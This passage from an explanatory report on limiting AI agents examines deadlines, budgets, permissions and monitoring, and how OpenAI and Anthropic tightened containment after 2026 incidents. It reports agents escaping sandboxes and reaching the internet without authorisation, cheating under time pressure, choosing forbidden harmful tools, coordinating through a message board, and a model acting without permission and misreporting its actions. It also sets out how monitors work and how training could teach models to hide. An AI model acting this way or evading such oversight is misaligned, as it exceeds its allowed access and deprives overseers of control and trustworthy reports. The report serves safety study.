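The accounting agent described earlier might still plan for the whole month even if the company stopped it every evening and started a new one each morning with the same notes. To shorten the plan, the company would have to score each day separately, and the model would have to expect that.

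Mallen of Redwood Research suggests that developers could tell the model how they will score it, in a part of the prompt that they always keep truthful. A model that has learned to trust such descriptions might act on a new one without further training. He doubts that developers could exploit this trust by lying, because models that keep learning during deployment would probably find out and stop believing them.

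Anthropic's experience in July also shows the risk of making false statements to models. In tests run by an outside organisation, Claude models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it open. The models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic thinks they may have explained away signs that the systems were real. It now asks testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "do not use the internet", instead of as claims about the environment.

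Smaller assignments can also make the model expect a shorter episode. Mallen's example is asking a reward seeker to use a small part of the budget to make one stage of training more efficient, instead of asking it to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. The agents then cooperate less well, a drawback he compares to bureaucracy in a large organisation.

A model may also exceed a limit it has been given. *Engagement Process* (2026) trained copies of the model Qwen3-8B on difficult maths problems, each with a stated budget of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. One copy earned a reward only if its answer was correct and within the stated budget. Another earned a reward for any correct answer, though training cut it off at 8,000 tokens.

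| Trained to | Correct answers within the 1,000-token budget |
|---|---|
| Answer correctly, with a fixed cut-off at 8,000 tokens | 28.4% |
| Answer correctly within the stated budget | 73.3% |

The copy with the fixed cut-off answered 78.6% of these problems correctly, so it could do the maths, but it kept writing past the 1,000 tokens it had been told to use. The cut-off had not taught it to follow a stated budget.

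Stronger agents are not much better at judging how much budget they need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five leading agents predict, at each step of a task, the least and the most budget they would still need, and raise an alert if they were unlikely to finish. The correlation between how well an agent did its tasks and how well it judged its budget was only about 0.35. They also found that training can improve this judgement. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) found a related weakness with clock time. People voted on whether an agent should use a tool again or answer from what it already knew, given how much time had passed, and the agents often chose differently.

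These studies measure how well agents manage time and tokens, not whether their goals stop at the limit. Poor judgement of time or tokens could make a reward seeker's harmful plan more likely to fail. It could also mean that the harness stops the run when the plan is half finished and has already done some damage.

### Can a deadline backfire?

If Mallen is right that reward seekers will try something blatant to rescue a failing run, a shorter deadline could lead to more cheating.

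Suppose an agent has an 18% chance of finishing its task honestly in each hour of work, and knows a quick cheat that works 70% of the time and gets it caught otherwise. Success of either kind earns 1, getting caught earns −1, and unfinished work earns 0. Cheating is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, which is better than handing in unfinished work but worse than finishing honestly. A reward seeker therefore does best by working honestly until the last few minutes and cheating only if it still hasn't finished.

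| Time limit | Runs that end in cheating |
|---|---|
| 12 hours | 9% |
| 6 hours | 30% |
| 3 hours | 55% |
| 1 hour | 82% |

A harmful plan that takes ten hours is possible only under the 12-hour limit. Cutting the limit from 12 hours to three rules out that plan but makes the quick cheat six times as common.

The agent waits until the last few minutes to cheat because it knows when they are, like the simulated robot that threw itself forward just before its time ran out. If the harness instead has the same small chance of stopping the run at every moment, and runs last six hours on average, honest work is worth about 0.55 at any point. Cheating is worth 0.4, so the agent never has a reason to cheat. If runs average less than about three hours and 20 minutes, cheating is the better choice from the start. A hidden deadline also prevents an honest agent from planning its work to fit, so it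 may leave a system half repaired when it stops.

Neither arrangement helps if the task is impossible, since honest work then earns no reward. Anthropic therefore asks testers to confirm that a task has a solution before they give it to an agent. During a month-long freeze on changes to its training environments, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including broken tasks and openness to cheating. In a September follow-up, Anthropic said it had added a pre-release test in which the agent can complete the task only by doing something it isn't allowed to do.

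Experiments show that agents break rules more often when they are short of time or resources. Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, gave each agent a task and two tools for completing it. One tool was harmful, and the instructions warned the agent not to use it. The safe tool always returned an error that was clearly not the agent's fault. The researchers then applied one of six kinds of pressure, including time limits, financial pressure and scarce resources, at rising levels. They ran 5,874 combinations of scenario and pressure.

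All six kinds of pressure made models more likely to choose the harmful tool. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it most often, with a score of 79.0%. Giving the harmful tools innocent names instead of harmful-sounding ones also raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the warnings about the tools' consequences stayed the same.

This is moderate evidence about deadlines. The safe tool never worked, so the agents faced an impossible task as well as a shortage of time. The tools were simulated, and the agents received no reward. To measure the effect of a deadline alone, researchers would need to give agents tasks they can finish and vary only the stated time limit.

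Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, describe how a deadline could lead to violations. When too few steps remain for the required checks, an agent must either skip them or fail its task. However, in a first experiment, they extended travel-planning tasks from the usual 10–20 steps to more than 50, and the agents followed fewer of their constraints. Compliance fell more for specific user requirements, such as a spending limit, than for common-sense ones. Removing time limits would therefore not prevent all violations, because agents can also drift from their instructions on long runs.

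In their main experiments, Jiang and Tang put rules in conflict with goals, for example by forbidding flights when only a flight could meet the user's deadline. They report that models with stronger reasoning abandoned the rules faster because they built better justifications. As a partial remedy, they propose separating the part of an agent that makes decisions from the signals that put it under pressure. For a time limit, the harness could track the time without showing it to the part that makes decisions.

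Last-minute cheating could also help developers, because a blatant attempt is easier to notice than a careful one. But Mallen warns that the misbehaviour may never look bad enough to make a company stop. An agent that hides one problem may also have to hide the cover-up, so each cover-up makes discovery worse for it. In July, recruiters on the message board looked for agents with little budget left, so a deadline can also make an agent easier for others to use.

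### Limits on long runs at OpenAI and Anthropic

After the summer's incidents, both companies focused more on what a run can reach and how quickly someone can stop it than on how long it may last. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models the company planned to release, stronger isolation of risky work from the internet, and the removal of shared services that might be vulnerable.

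OpenAI added multi-stage monitoring. Detectors read the model's internal activity at every token, and automated investigators examine anything suspicious. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the run unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as what it monitors, far more than a simple timer would use.

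Anthropic's August measures act faster. When its classifier detects an agent probing the boundaries of a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built a modified version for training that avoids giving the model a reason to evade it. If every run the classifier stopped also earned a low score, training could teach the model to hide better. OpenAI's emphasis is somewhat different. Its September guidelines recommend giving lower scores to models that try to exploit their environment, and it tries to limit the risk of hiding by keeping automated graders from seeing the model's written reasoning.

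Under the September guidelines, a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. In August, staff had to decide to pause a run. The guidelines also require several senior staff to review a run's safety documents, and any one of them can veto the run. These rules apply only to reinforcement learning, so they don't cover an agent working for customers or for OpenAI's own staff.

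OpenAI published results from the new monitoring in October. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when the company replayed the records of the July attack, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system knowing what had happened, and a replay cannot show what the agents would have done if somebody had stopped some of them.

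A real breach in September is better evidence. A model in training used a mistake in the network settings to reach the internet. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company had its strongest models attack the new containment. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that OpenAI had isolated. The last finding matters most for resets, because a clean workspace gives little protection if another agent can pass back what the reset removed.

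*Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the responsible approach for now is for OpenAI to train its most advanced models without live internet access, and that the July attack showed OpenAI should not rely on sandboxing alone. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Control Room stops a research task's output within 35 seconds of a staff order.

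In the earlier example of a hundred agents searching for a credential, stopping them after 35 seconds would leave them a 73% chance of success, compared with 98% after 30 minutes. But the 35 seconds run from the order to stop, and staff can take much longer than that to notice a problem and decide to give the order. An automatic stop removes the wait for a decision, though it can act only on events that the monitoring detects.

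By December, OpenAI was also proposing limits on the models themselves. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed level of capability. At the first level, the test would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because OpenAI finds that monitoring gets harder as models improve. The proposal does not settle who would enforce the limits.

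### Narrower permissions and human approval

Permissions limit harm differently from time limits and budget caps because they apply throughout the episode. The table compares the safeguards on three cases from earlier sections.

| Safeguard | PocketOS deletion | One agent's search for three payroll credentials | July attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour limit | No effect, since it took nine seconds | Prevents it, if no notes carry over | Little effect if other agents can continue the work |
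| Cap of 120 actions | No effect, since it took one request | Prevents it, if no notes carry over | Little effect if many agents each do a small part |
| Reset after each run | No effect, since the database was elsewhere | Clears notes, but not credentials copied elsewhere | New agents can set up another message board |
| Narrower permissions | A token for a test copy would have prevented it | Prevents it, if the agent cannot read the credentials | Helps only if the shared services have no way out |
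| Enforced human approval | Would have given the owner a chance to refuse | Can stop the final step into payroll | Helps only where the attacked systems ask for it |

Narrower permissions help in all three cases, but only if the developer has found every route. In April, before the July incidents, Anthropic had begun reducing the number of people and programs with permanent access to sensitive systems and blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. It also asks outside testers to keep the keys to a model outside the environment where the model works.

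Restrictions can create the same pressure as a deadline. Jiang and Tang observe that an agent may treat breaking a fixed rule as sensible flexibility when the rule prevents it from acting in time. A permission the agent cannot exceed is safer here than a written rule, though it can still leave the agent unable to finish its task.

Human approval is slow, so it works best when a developer saves it for irreversible actions. If a person spent one minute on each of the 10,000 actions that $100 can buy, the review would take almost a week without a break. If 1% of the actions were irreversible and only those needed approval, the review would take an hour and 40 minutes.

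Approval also fails if it depends on the agent to ask for it. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report on GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that OpenAI decided not to release in September. In tests, the model would go ahead with a task without asking the user for permission, and it was not always honest about what it had done. An approval rule in that model's instructions would have given little protection. The company that hosts a database can enforce approval itself by refusing to delete anything until the owner confirms.
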